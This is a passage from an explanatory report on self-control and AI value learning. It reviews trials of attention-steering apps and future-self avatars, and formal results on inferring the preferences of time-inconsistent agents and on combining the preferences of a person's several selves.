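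Lukoff and colleagues tested whether people would do better with a restriction they could lift at any moment. They built an Android app for watching YouTube and recruited 46 Americans who were trying, or about to try, to change how they used YouTube. Participants spent one week with an Explore version, full of recommendations and autoplaying videos, and another with a Focus version, which opened on a search bar and hid recommendations by default. In the last week, they used a Switch version, which let them move between the two modes with a tap. After sessions in the app, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much in control they felt, how satisfied they were, and how well the session fitted their personal goals. The median ratings are below.

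| Version | Minutes used in the week | Control | Satisfaction | Fit with goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People preferred the version with the least binding restrictions, but they did not just leave it in Explore mode. Many began in Focus mode, found the video they had come for, and only then turned on the recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues think this version worked because it kept temptation away when people opened the app. That is closer to avoiding temptation than to Ainslie's resolve, and nothing was at stake if a user changed modes.

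The trial has several weaknesses as a test of self-control. Everyone used Switch last, when they already knew both modes, so practice or familiarity could explain part of its lead over Focus. That lead was statistically significant only for satisfaction. The Explore version was worse than YouTube because it offered no personal recommendations and added the word "viral" to every search. Participants used the app for a small part of their total viewing, and nobody measured their YouTube use during the trial.

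Although Focus was meant to protect people from distraction, they spent more time in it than in Explore. They also rated it higher on all three scales. Some had wanted to watch less, but in an earlier survey of 606 YouTube users by Lukoff and colleagues, only 37 percent of the goals people named were about spending less time, and about half were about watching better things. A learner that assumed that the long-run self wants less screen time would have been wrong about many of these people. People gave their ratings just after closing the app, however, and might have judged the session differently the next morning.

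### An assistant that watches the screen

A language model can often distinguish a lecture on YouTube from a music video, which a blocker can't do. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that first asks what the user intends to do. If the answer is vague, such as "study", it asks up to two more questions about the subject and the materials. It then checks the screen every two seconds, and a language model scores how far the content departs from the stated intention. If the departure is large enough, the assistant sends a polite notification, which the user can dismiss. The user can also report a mistake, and the assistant uses this feedback in later judgments.

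In a three-week trial, 22 people each tried three programs: the assistant, a simple app that reminded them of their intention, and one that only logged their activity. They were off task 16.6 percent of the time with the simple reminder and 10.4 percent with the assistant. With the assistant, they also rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions (4.44 against 4.23) and felt more absorbed in what they were doing.

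Because the comparison includes a reminder, writing down a goal can't explain the whole result. But the main outcome is less independent than it looks, because a language model also estimated how much time people spent off task. A person who learned to keep the screen looking relevant would score well. In a separate test on 77 hours of recorded computer use, the assistant judged correctly about 88 percent of the time, but the researchers made the off-task examples by pairing the activity from one session with the intention from another. Real distractions can be harder to spot, particularly when they begin as part of the work. Participants complained about mistaken judgments and too many notifications.

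The assistant also has to judge what counts as a distraction, and it does so by the intention that the user typed at the start. This is sensible for a tool that people choose to turn on and can stop at any time. But if someone sits down to write a report and ends up answering a friend in trouble, the screen no longer matches the intention, whether they gave in to a distraction or found something better to do. The trial shows that the assistant helped people do what they had said they would do, but not whether their intentions were right or whether such help is fair to the self who wanted to stop.

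### A conversation with an older self

Hershfield, one of the two commentators who proposed the dictator game as a model of how people treat their future selves, has since helped test chatbots that speak for a future self. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. The researchers then built an avatar of each participant as they might be in thirty years, with an artificially aged face, a copy of their voice, and memories that a language model wrote from what the participant had said about their life and hopes.

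The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group talked to a future self who had taken option A, another to one who had taken option B, and a third to both. A fourth group talked to both and to a future self who had taken a third option invented by the system. A control group imagined the future with written guidance but no avatar.

People who met an avatar of only one future self were more likely than the control group to move towards the option that avatar had taken. Those who met both avatars moved in both directions. Those who met the third avatar were more likely than the control group to choose an option they had not mentioned before, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering instead of a doctor or an engineer.

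This is good evidence that such avatars can persuade, but it undermines the idea that they speak for the long-run self. The same young person could have an older self who was glad to have become a doctor or one who was glad to have become an engineer, and the experimenters chose which to create. Neither avatar was based on knowledge of how that life would go. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the avatars as simulations and warn about the influence of one-sided ones. They also recorded only people's stated choices soon after the conversation, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone went to a different school. And choosing between two careers isn't the usual self-control problem, since neither option is a temptation. A closer test would use a chatbot that spoke for a smoker's older self when the smoker reached for a cigarette.

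### After the help ends

A commitment device that works while in place may leave a person's self-control stronger, weaker or unchanged after it is removed. Theories of willpower disagree about which to expect. Practice might turn a restriction into a habit, or a few weeks of success might convince someone that they can keep a rule of their own. But some people would be better off without the help in Bénabou and Tirole's account.

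The trials above are poorly suited to settling this. In the Philippine bank, almost everyone whose account matured renewed it immediately, so there was hardly anyone to observe without an account. Carrera and colleagues tracked attendance during the four weeks the contracts were in force. Lukoff and colleagues had participants delete the study's app at the end of the third week, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues ended their study with a questionnaire.

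When researchers paid people to go to a gym regularly for a month, attendance stayed somewhat higher after the payments stopped, mainly because of people who had rarely gone before. This is encouraging evidence about habits but little evidence about willpower, because someone who has come to enjoy the gym, or to dislike it less, has less temptation to resist.

A trial could separate habit from greater confidence in one's own resolve by withdrawing an AI assistant from a random half of its users and then seeing how they cope with a temptation the assistant had never dealt with. A habit of ignoring YouTube during working hours should be little use against late-night online shopping, for example, but greater confidence might carry over. The researchers would also need to ask people beforehand how confident they were, because in Bénabou and Tirole's model this confidence determines whether outside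 control helps or harms them.

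## Algorithms that infer values from inconsistent choices

Field trials show that an observer can easily misread a single choice, such as signing a gym contract. An algorithm can instead look for the mixture of values, beliefs and self-control problems that best explains a whole sequence of choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built an early algorithm of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In one of their examples, a person smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

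### A walk past the doughnut shop

In the researchers' example, Alice is looking for lunch in a small town drawn as a grid. The town has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but on the way she passes the further of the two branches and stops there for a doughnut. This is odd even if she prefers doughnuts, because someone who wanted one all along would have gone to the nearer branch. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shops.

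Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doughnut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 16, and k is 1 per step.

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start | Value at the door of the further branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch | 8 | 10/9 = 1.11 | |
| Further doughnut branch | 9 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10 |
| Café by the short route | 11 | 16/12 = 1.33 | 16/3 = 5.33 |
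| Café by the long route | 13 | 16/14 = 1.14 | |

Alice is naive. At the start, taking the short route to the café looks best to her, but when she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut looks better. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 1.00 to her now. The best option she would actually follow through on is the long route, worth 1.14.

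In the algorithm's model of a walker, the value of taking action a in place s, seen from a distance of d steps, is

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)],

where U is the immediate utility, E means the expected value, and s′ and a′ are the next place and the next action. The walker chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU). If α is 0, the choice is random, and if α is large, the walker almost always takes the best action. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive walker assumes that their later self will discount from today's standpoint, at distance d + 1. A sophisticated walker knows that the later self will choose at distance 0, as everyone does when the moment comes.

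The algorithm then infers what the walker is like from the observed route. It considers many possible walkers, who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which shops are open, their type, their k and their α. It starts by treating all walkers within set limits as equally likely, then multiplies each one's probability by the chance that such a walker would take that route.

The algorithm inferred from Alice's walk that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. With the numbers above, a learner given k and the café's value could place the doughnut's value between 5.3 and 12. She would have walked past the door if the value were lower, and gone straight to the nearer branch if it were higher.

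From three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once, the algorithm inferred a preference for the café with probability 0.59, whereas counting meals would suggest a preference for doughnuts. The detour matters so much because a consistent doughnut lover has no reason to take it. For example, if a doughnut lover would make each doughnut trip with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.02, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.016. If the probabilities for an easily tempted café lover are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the chance is 0.032, about twice as high. The result also depends on the algorithm's starting assumptions. The probability of a café preference rose above 0.59 when Evans and colleagues gave very erratic walkers a lower initial probability.

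They showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent judged that the walker preferred the café. This is weak evidence that most people would judge the same way, because if people were evenly split, a sample of 50 would still produce a majority for the café at least that large about a third of the time. Still, about half of the 50 evidently did not judge by the number of meals.

In another experiment, 120 judges knew that the walker was familiar with all the restaurants, and had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. A further 71 judges saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested false beliefs or different tastes more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have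 known about the nearer branch, or might have liked the further one better. The algorithm also ranked such explanations above temptation. A single short walk is consistent with many explanations, and choosing between them depends largely on prior knowledge of the person.

These experiments test whether the algorithm's inferences resemble an onlooker's, and onlookers can be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard. They also define what Alice prefers as whatever has the higher utility before discounting, so the algorithm leaves out the possibility that her impatience is part of what she values.

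### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that every such algorithm needs an assumption of this sort. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns those rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

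Three other accounts fit Alice's behaviour as well as the temptation explanation does. She might be perfectly rational and value exactly the steps she took, for their own sake. She might value nothing and have a planner that produces this walk regardless. Or she might hate every step and always choose what she wants least.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any account that fits Alice contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd account is that shortest description with a few lines of code added, so it is among the simplest accounts possible.

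They also prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the length almost unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who loves the café and usually acts sensibly from someone who hates it and usually acts against their own interests.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person would be much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than for wine. This is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", but the result about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

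More observation won't help, because the proofs already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. The learner needs assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that can't be learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of them.

The absurd accounts matter less than they might seem to. Nobody would build a system that concluded that Alice hates cafés, and the mild assumption that people usually get roughly what they want is enough to rule that conclusion out. The assumption doesn't help with harder cases, such as the person who skips the housework for a party, because that person gets roughly what they want whether or not they are biased.

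### Learning the bias from data

Even designers who list the possible biases may omit the one that a person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

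Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations by simulated agents, who moved around random grids looking for rewarding squares. In one version, the researchers provided the rewards for 7,000 of the grids. The network used these to learn how the agent planned, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they provided none of the rewards. They first trained the network to plan like a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

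With that starting point, the second version earned an average of about 86 percent of the available reward when it acted on what it had inferred, compared with about 3 percent without it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the demonstrations alone don't distinguish an agent who seeks the rewards from one who seeks to avoid them.

The table gives the percentage of the available reward that different learners earned after watching hyperbolic discounters. The learners in the first three results columns use neural networks, while the learner in the last column uses an exact planning formula that assumes the agent is rational.

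| Simulated agent | Assumes rationality | Assumes random errors | Learns from known rewards | Exact formula, assumes rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Naive, with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 48.0 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that a neural network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of its flexibility. The top two rows support this, but the bottom two don't, because the exact formula failed badly once the agents also made random errors, as people do.

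The scores may also overstate every learner's ability, because a learner can earn most of the reward in a grid by finding the best square and staying there, without accounting for temptation. Both versions also assume that an agent plans the same way in every task. People may not, since someone can be patient about money and very impatient about cigarettes.

### When a known weakness helps

The learner with known rewards did better when the agents made random errors than when they didn't. One likely reason is that a flawless agent always picks the better option, however small the difference. An agent that errs at random makes fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to it, so the learner can infer how much it matters from how often the agent errs.

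Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that many other kinds of irrationality can also be informative if the learner knows about them. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed. One who plans only three steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify the right reward function out of four, while watching the far-sighted driver gave it almost none.

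Beth's detour is informative for the same reason. If a very patient walker goes straight to the café, an observer learns only that the doughnut is worth less than 16 to them. If Beth takes the long way round, an observer who knows that her k is 1 can infer that the doughnut is worth between 5.3 and 10.3 to her. If it were worth less, she could trust herself on the short route, and if it were worth more, she would settle for the nearer branch.

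In small random environments, Chan and colleagues compared rational agents with eight kinds of irrational ones. Seven of the eight, including hyperbolic discounters, revealed, at some strength of their bias, more about their rewards than rational agents did. But the simulated hyperbolic discounters correctly foresee how they will value things later, so these simulations provide little evidence about naive people, who don't.

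A learner that treated biased agents as rational apart from random errors did very badly, sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Getting the kind of bias right but its strength wrong was often much less harmful. For example, an observer of Beth who believed that k was 0.2 would put the doughnut's value between 11.4 and 11.6, which is far too precise and excludes the true value of 10. But they would still be right that she prefers the café.

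*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, suggests that the learner's overconfidence may explain part of the damage. Chan and colleagues had chosen in advance the rate of random errors in the learner's model of the person, whereas Ghosal and colleagues estimated it from a few tasks in which they already knew the person's goal. With the estimated rate, a model of random errors worked reasonably well even for agents with several systematic biases, including short-sightedness.

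They also found that underestimating people's rationality is safer than overestimating it. A learner that assumes few errors treats each one as strong evidence against the person's true values. Assuming more errors leads it to weaker conclusions, which protects it from serious mistakes, but it would also treat Beth's detour as a wrong turning and miss what the detour reveals.

### Gym members who behave alike

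Even a learner with the correct behavioural model can't always recover a person's values. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the person's type and discount function, understands the environment completely, and has unlimited observations. They ask which reward functions it still could not tell apart.

They define noisy versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the value that type of agent calculates for the action.

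The probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q values of the actions available at one point. If every option at the gym became better by 5, the member would choose exactly as before. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) can be any number for each situation s but must be the same for every action available there. Reward functions related in this way differ by *potential shaping*. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines their rewards "up to potential shaping", meaning that reward functions related in this way are indistinguishable and all others can be told apart.

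For an exponential discounter, this ambiguity is often harmless, because reward functions that differ by potential shaping have the same best policy as long as the system using them keeps the person's discount rate. If the system discounts differently, those reward functions can have different best policies.

The single-visit gym example shows why. The first row below gives the original rewards, and the other rows are illustrations made by potential shaping. Going home without joining is worth 0 to all three members.

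| Member | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Leaving after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Regretful joiner | 19 | −56 | 30 | −40 |
| Membership collector | 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 |

The regretful joiner loves signing up and then suffers whatever they do. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, and joining and leaving is worth 19 − 40/2 = −1, the same values as for the original member. Once at the gym, leaving is worth −40 and exercising −41 to the regretful joiner, compared with 0 and −1 for the original member. Both prefer leaving by 1, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

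Now suppose a system removes the discounting and adds up the rewards. The original member gets 13 from joining and exercising, so the system should encourage it. The regretful joiner, who behaves the same way, gets 19 − 56 + 30 = −7, so the system should keep them away from the gym.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends beyond one example. Their Theorem 9 applies to every task in which a person's choices affect the chance of reaching some later stage before the end, which includes nearly all tasks. If two discount functions give different weights to the next period, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. Theorem 8 proves that the same problem arises in at least one task when the discount functions agree about the next period but differ at some longer delay, provided that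 a task can last that long.

When the second discount function is exponential, both theorems guarantee a twin with a different best policy. For other kinds of discounting, they guarantee only that the agents choose with different probabilities, and the difference may be small.

Someone who discounts exponentially at one rate also has twins under another rate, but a system serving that person can avoid the problem by using the person's own rate. Using a hyperbolic discounter's own curve isn't enough, because the person's preferred plan changes with the date. The system has to either choose a date from which to judge plans or replace the curve with a consistent one.

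One objection is that nobody loses 40 by walking out of a gym. In practice, a learner should treat such rewards as very unlikely from the start. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, and it seems safe here.

The membership collector is much harder to dismiss. This member likes joining and finds exercise mildly pleasant but bad for them later. A naive collector joins because joining and then leaving is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1, so they leave. A naive original member also joins, with an expected value of 1, and leaves for the same reason. But only the original member meant to exercise. Even a learner designed only to serve the self who signed up, using that self's own discounting, couldn't infer from the behaviour what that self wanted.

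These results apply to tasks with a finite number of situations that must end within a fixed number of steps. The number of steps is limited because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a steady reward that lasted forever would have infinite value. The main results therefore don't cover a weekly decision about going to the gym that has no known end. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly how much a resolute agent's behaviour reveals, and what happens when the learner assumes the wrong discount function. They also don't try to say which of the three types is closest to real people.

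### What more data could settle

A learner could ask people about their plans. At sign-up, a naive original member would say that they were going to exercise, and the collector would say that they weren't. The members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study expected to go more than twice as often as they did, which suggests that many of them were not collectors. The learner has to assume that people report their expectations honestly. Even then, sophisticated members expect to go home and will say so, even if they wish they could exercise. Asking what they wish they would do might reveal that wish, as long as they don't just give the answer that sounds most virtuous.

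Menu choices could help an algorithm infer the values of sophisticated people. Suppose one person has the original rewards, and another has the same cost of joining but the collector's values for exercise and its later effects. Both foresee leaving the gym, so both stay at home. The gym then offers a contract with a fine of 2 for leaving without exercising, which would make either of them exercise. The person with the original rewards signs, because joining and exercising is worth 1 to them in advance. The other refuses, because joining and exercising is worth −1 + 2/2 − 6/3 = −2 to them in advance.

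This inference assumes that people choose contracts for their effect on behaviour, but many gym members in Carrera and colleagues' trial seem not to have done so. An algorithm would do better to learn from repeated choices, or from the prices people are willing to pay.

It may also help to watch someone in several environments. If people had to join one period earlier, joining and then leaving would still be worth −1 to the original member, but 19 − 40/3 = 5.67 to the regretful joiner. A sophisticated original member would stay at home, and a sophisticated regretful joiner would join. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) mentions an earlier proof that two suitably different environments can be enough to identify a reward function. That approach assumes that the person's values stay the same in both and that the learner knows how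 the person chooses. If the planner is unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, however many environments the learner observes.

Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which a learner can identify both an investor's values and an unusual pattern of discounting, such as giving extra weight to the years when the investor's children will be at college. But in this model the weights are tied to calendar dates, as with the birthday champagne in Strotz's example, so the investor has no reason to abandon an earlier plan. The learner must also know what the investor would do at every date and every level of wealth, which is far more than a record of past trades can show.

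Researchers can also learn about people's mistakes from tasks with known rewards, such as those Shah and Ghosal used. They can give people a goal, observe how those people fall short of it, and use the results to interpret choices about the people's own goals. This assumes that people make the same mistakes in both settings, which is doubtful for self-control in particular, because a volunteer who steers a figure past a doughnut shop on a screen gets no real doughnut for giving in.

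## How to represent a person who bargains with themselves

The learners described so far can allow for temptation, but in their models a choice never changes what the person expects of themselves. So they leave out willpower as Ainslie describes it, and can misread someone whose tastes never change.

### Watching someone keep a rule

This example is original to this report. Nina goes to the gym every Tuesday. Her cost (16), benefit (30) and discount curve (k = 1) are the same as those of the member in the earlier weekly example. So when Tuesday comes, that day's visit, considered on its own, is worth −1 to her.

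She goes anyway because she has a personal rule. She thinks she has a 90 percent chance of making each of the next three visits if she goes today, and a 10 percent chance if she skips. Together, those visits are worth 2.72 to her, so by going today she gains 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.18 in expected value and gives up 1.

Suppose a learner knows the cost and her k, but assumes that she decides about each visit separately. Then she would go only if half the benefit exceeded the cost of 16, so the learner must infer a benefit above 32. If it doesn't know her k, it could keep the benefit at 30 and infer a k below 0.875, which would make her seem more patient than she is.

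These errors lead to wrong predictions. If the gym announces that it will close for good after this Tuesday, the learner will predict that Nina will go one last time. If Ainslie is right, Nina will stay at home, because she has no later visits to protect.

One Tuesday, Nina goes to a party instead. She now doubts herself, and thinks that going the following week would raise the chance of each later visit only from 10 percent to 30 percent. That increase is worth 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, less than the effort of 1, so she stays at home. Every further Tuesday at home confirms her doubts. The effort, the benefit and her discount curve are the same as before.

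The learner could explain her 20 weeks of attendance followed by 10 of absence in two ways. It could treat her tastes as fixed and her absences as random errors. Under the usual model of such errors (with α = 1), someone who goes two weeks in three has a benefit of about 33.4, so the learner would expect her back at the gym most weeks. Or it could infer that her tastes changed when she stopped going. This fits the record much better, but any benefit below 32 would explain the absences, so the learner can't tell whether she still values exercise at 30 or doesn't value it at all. An assistant that relied on this inference might cancel her membership even if she still values exercise.

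Both of Nina's patterns are self-sustaining under the same payoffs, which is why Ainslie denies that incentives determine a single choice. Personal rules, he writes, "both create and depend on regularities of choice". A person's behavior also depends on how they interpret their past choices, and he sees no limit to the possible interpretations.

### Four descriptions of the same person

The simplest representation gives a person one long-run utility function and a bias that distorts their choices. Evans and colleagues used it to model the walkers who pass the doughnut shop. It works well when the bias is the only reason a person's behaviour departs from their values. An AI system that used it to model Nina would mistake a rule for a strong taste or for patience.

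A second approach gives each successive self its own utility function. This suits people whose values really change, as they may when someone becomes a parent. But the learner sees each self make only one choice. Unless the designer links the selves, the learner can explain any record of choices by assigning new values whenever the behaviour changes.

A third represents the person as a short-run self (System 1) and a long-run self (System 2). Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, built a learner of this kind. In his example, System 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while System 2 values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overruling System 1 reduces its payoff by ψ times whatever System 1 loses. For a snack now, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ to System 2 and the doughnut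 −1, so the person picks the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. For tomorrow's snack, System 1's loss is multiplied by 0.6 and System 2's values by 0.99. This raises the threshold to 3.3, so someone with a ψ of 3 will order a smoothie for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today.

Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid that contained both snacks. They ate the doughnut if they started close to it, and otherwise walked around it to reach the smoothie. A learner that assumed rationality inferred that they liked doughnuts, whereas one with the correct two-system model inferred that only System 1 did. The test was favourable to the learners, which were given the true discount rates and 50 walks from every starting square. Even so, one learner with a slightly wrong two-system model, in which System 1 didn't foresee System 2's later interference, also inferred that the people liked doughnuts.

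A learner that models Nina as two selves would misread her in a different way. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, her long-run self gains 14 from a visit and loses 16γ by overruling the short-run self, so she goes if γ is below 0.875. When she stops going, the learner must infer that γ has risen, meaning that self-control has become harder for her. It might then suggest a commitment contract, which would get her to the gym but might not restore her confidence, because in Bénabou and Tirole's model people learn nothing about their own willpower from visits that someone else forces on them.

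A fourth representation would add a hidden state that records which rules the person keeps and how confident they are of keeping them. For Nina, this could be just two numbers: her chance of making later visits if she goes today, and her chance if she skips. The learner would infer both from her record and update them each week. No published learner appears to do this, or to model bundling or test cases in any other way. Peysakhovich's learner is among the closest, but it models neither bundling nor test cases.

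Such a learner would be hard to build. Ainslie thinks that a run of good behaviour has two opposite effects: it adds to the reputation that a person stakes on the next choice, but it also lets them feel they have earned a break. The designer would have to decide which effect is stronger, and whether a lapse at a party breaks the person's rule or counts as an acceptable exception. With enough freedom over rules and excuses, the model could fit any record of choices, so it would predict nothing.

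| Representation | Main assumption | Why Nina went, then stopped | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long-run utility plus bias | Impatience distorts a single set of values | Her taste for exercise, or her patience, was high and then fell | Mistakes rules for tastes |
| Separate utilities for successive selves | Each self has its own values | Later selves care less about exercise | Invents a change of values to explain a change in behaviour |
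| Long-run and short-run self | Restraint has a cost | Restraint became more costly | Mistakes lost confidence for a weak will |
| Hidden state of rules and confidence | The designer knows how people interpret their own choices | A lapse reduced her confidence | Can explain almost any record |

Two observations would help a learner choose between these accounts. Suppose the gym had closed for a week of repairs before the party. If Nina's attendance was only a habit, the closure should have weakened it about as much as the party did. If she was keeping a rule, the closure should have had little effect, because it gave her no reason to doubt herself. The learner could also ask her every week how likely she is to go next month. Under the rule account, her estimates should fall sharply after the party, even if she still says that exercise is worth the effort.

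### Combining selves who disagree

A system that represents a person as more than one self needs a way to combine those selves' preferences when it acts for the person. In a made-up example, an assistant is planning Nina's Tuesday, and it knows how much her Monday self and her self at the gym each value four plans compared with staying at home.

| Plan | Monday self | Self at the gym | Sum | Product |
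|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full workout | 8 | −2 | 6 | Ruled out |
| Short workout | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Swim | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each self's valuation by a weight and adds the results. The philosopher Pettigrew defends this kind of approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, arguing that someone deciding whether to adopt a child should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. With equal weights, the assistant chooses the short workout. If Monday's self counts three times as much, it chooses the full workout, which scores 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 2 = 5.5, while the short one scores 4.75. The method always gives an answer, but somebody has to choose the weights and put both selves' values on the same scale.

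The *unanimity* test requires no weights. A plan passes if every self likes it at least as much as the default, here staying at home. The full workout fails, and both the short workout and the swim pass. But Monday's self prefers the short workout and the self at the gym prefers the swim, so the test doesn't rank one above the other.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargains between two people, does choose a plan. It rules out plans that leave either party worse off than they would be without a deal. For each remaining plan, it multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal, then picks the plan with the highest product, which here is the swim. Doubling all of one self's numbers would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged, so the selves don't need a common scale.

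The verdict also depends on whether the assistant evaluates one visit or a whole policy. In the original weekly example, a single visit fails the unanimity test because the self at the gym gets −1 instead of 0. But if the choice is between going every week and never going, each Tuesday's self gives up 1 and gains at least 1.33 from later visits, if any remain. Every self except the last would therefore choose the policy. However, each would prefer that only the others follow it, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they will keep to it.

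A bargain can also be unfair even if everyone agrees to it. Suppose Monday's self signs a contract that makes staying at home worth −3 to the self at the gym but leaves it at 0 for Monday's self. The full workout now passes the unanimity test, since −2 is better than −3. The Nash solution is the short workout, which scores 6 × 4 = 24, against 3 × 6 = 18 for the swim. Monday's self gets better terms by moving first and worsening the other self's alternative. A method that starts from the existing default will preserve any unfairness in it.

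The bargains people strike with themselves may not match any of these solutions. A learner that treated every stable rule as a fair compromise would infer that Ainslie's miser had found the right balance between spending and saving.

### Why combining patient and impatient motives causes reversals

Weighted sums cause a further problem when the parties discount at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Both discount exponentially, with daily discount factors of 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience, and they choose whatever gives them the highest total utility. A reward of 10 today is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them, while 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait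 for the 15. The couple's preference reverses even though each partner's own preferences are consistent over time.

This happens because Constantine's valuations shrink faster with delay. The two have equal influence over what happens today, but Patience has about 99 percent of the influence over what happens in ten days. As that day approaches, Constantine's share of the influence rises again.

Averaging many exponential discounters can produce an exact hyperbola, as noted earlier for groups of people. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is Nina's curve, so motives that are each consistent over time could together produce her preference reversals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that inconsistent individuals may be combining motives in this way, though their proof doesn't show that real people do.

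Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group discount at different rates, any smooth formula for combining their preferences that respects what they unanimously prefer and ranks plans consistently over time must follow one member and ignore the rest. A system that serves both a patient and an impatient motive therefore can't avoid inconsistency by averaging them differently.

They also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for others who discounted at different rates. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time. Just under a third seemed to care only about the total payoff, while the others also tried to limit inequality.

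The theorem requires the group to rank plans the same way whatever the date. A couple could avoid reversals by keeping the first day's weights forever, but then Constantine would soon have almost no influence. Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, found the same difficulty within one person. His *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017) describes someone who discounts a short-term reward, such as food or drugs, more steeply than a long-term one. The person restarts the discounting each day, so they make long-term plans and then abandon them when a pleasure is close. Armstrong considers three ways to fix this.

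One option is to freeze the person's present valuation and apply it from then on. With the couple's discount factors, a short-term pleasure ten days away has less than 1 percent of the weight of an equal long-term reward that day, and its share keeps falling. Freezing therefore removes most of what the person enjoys. In a reply to the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing is correct by definition, because someone designing a successor today would rationally give it the values they have today. But the same person would freeze a different valuation tomorrow, so the argument supports whichever self is in charge when the system arrives.

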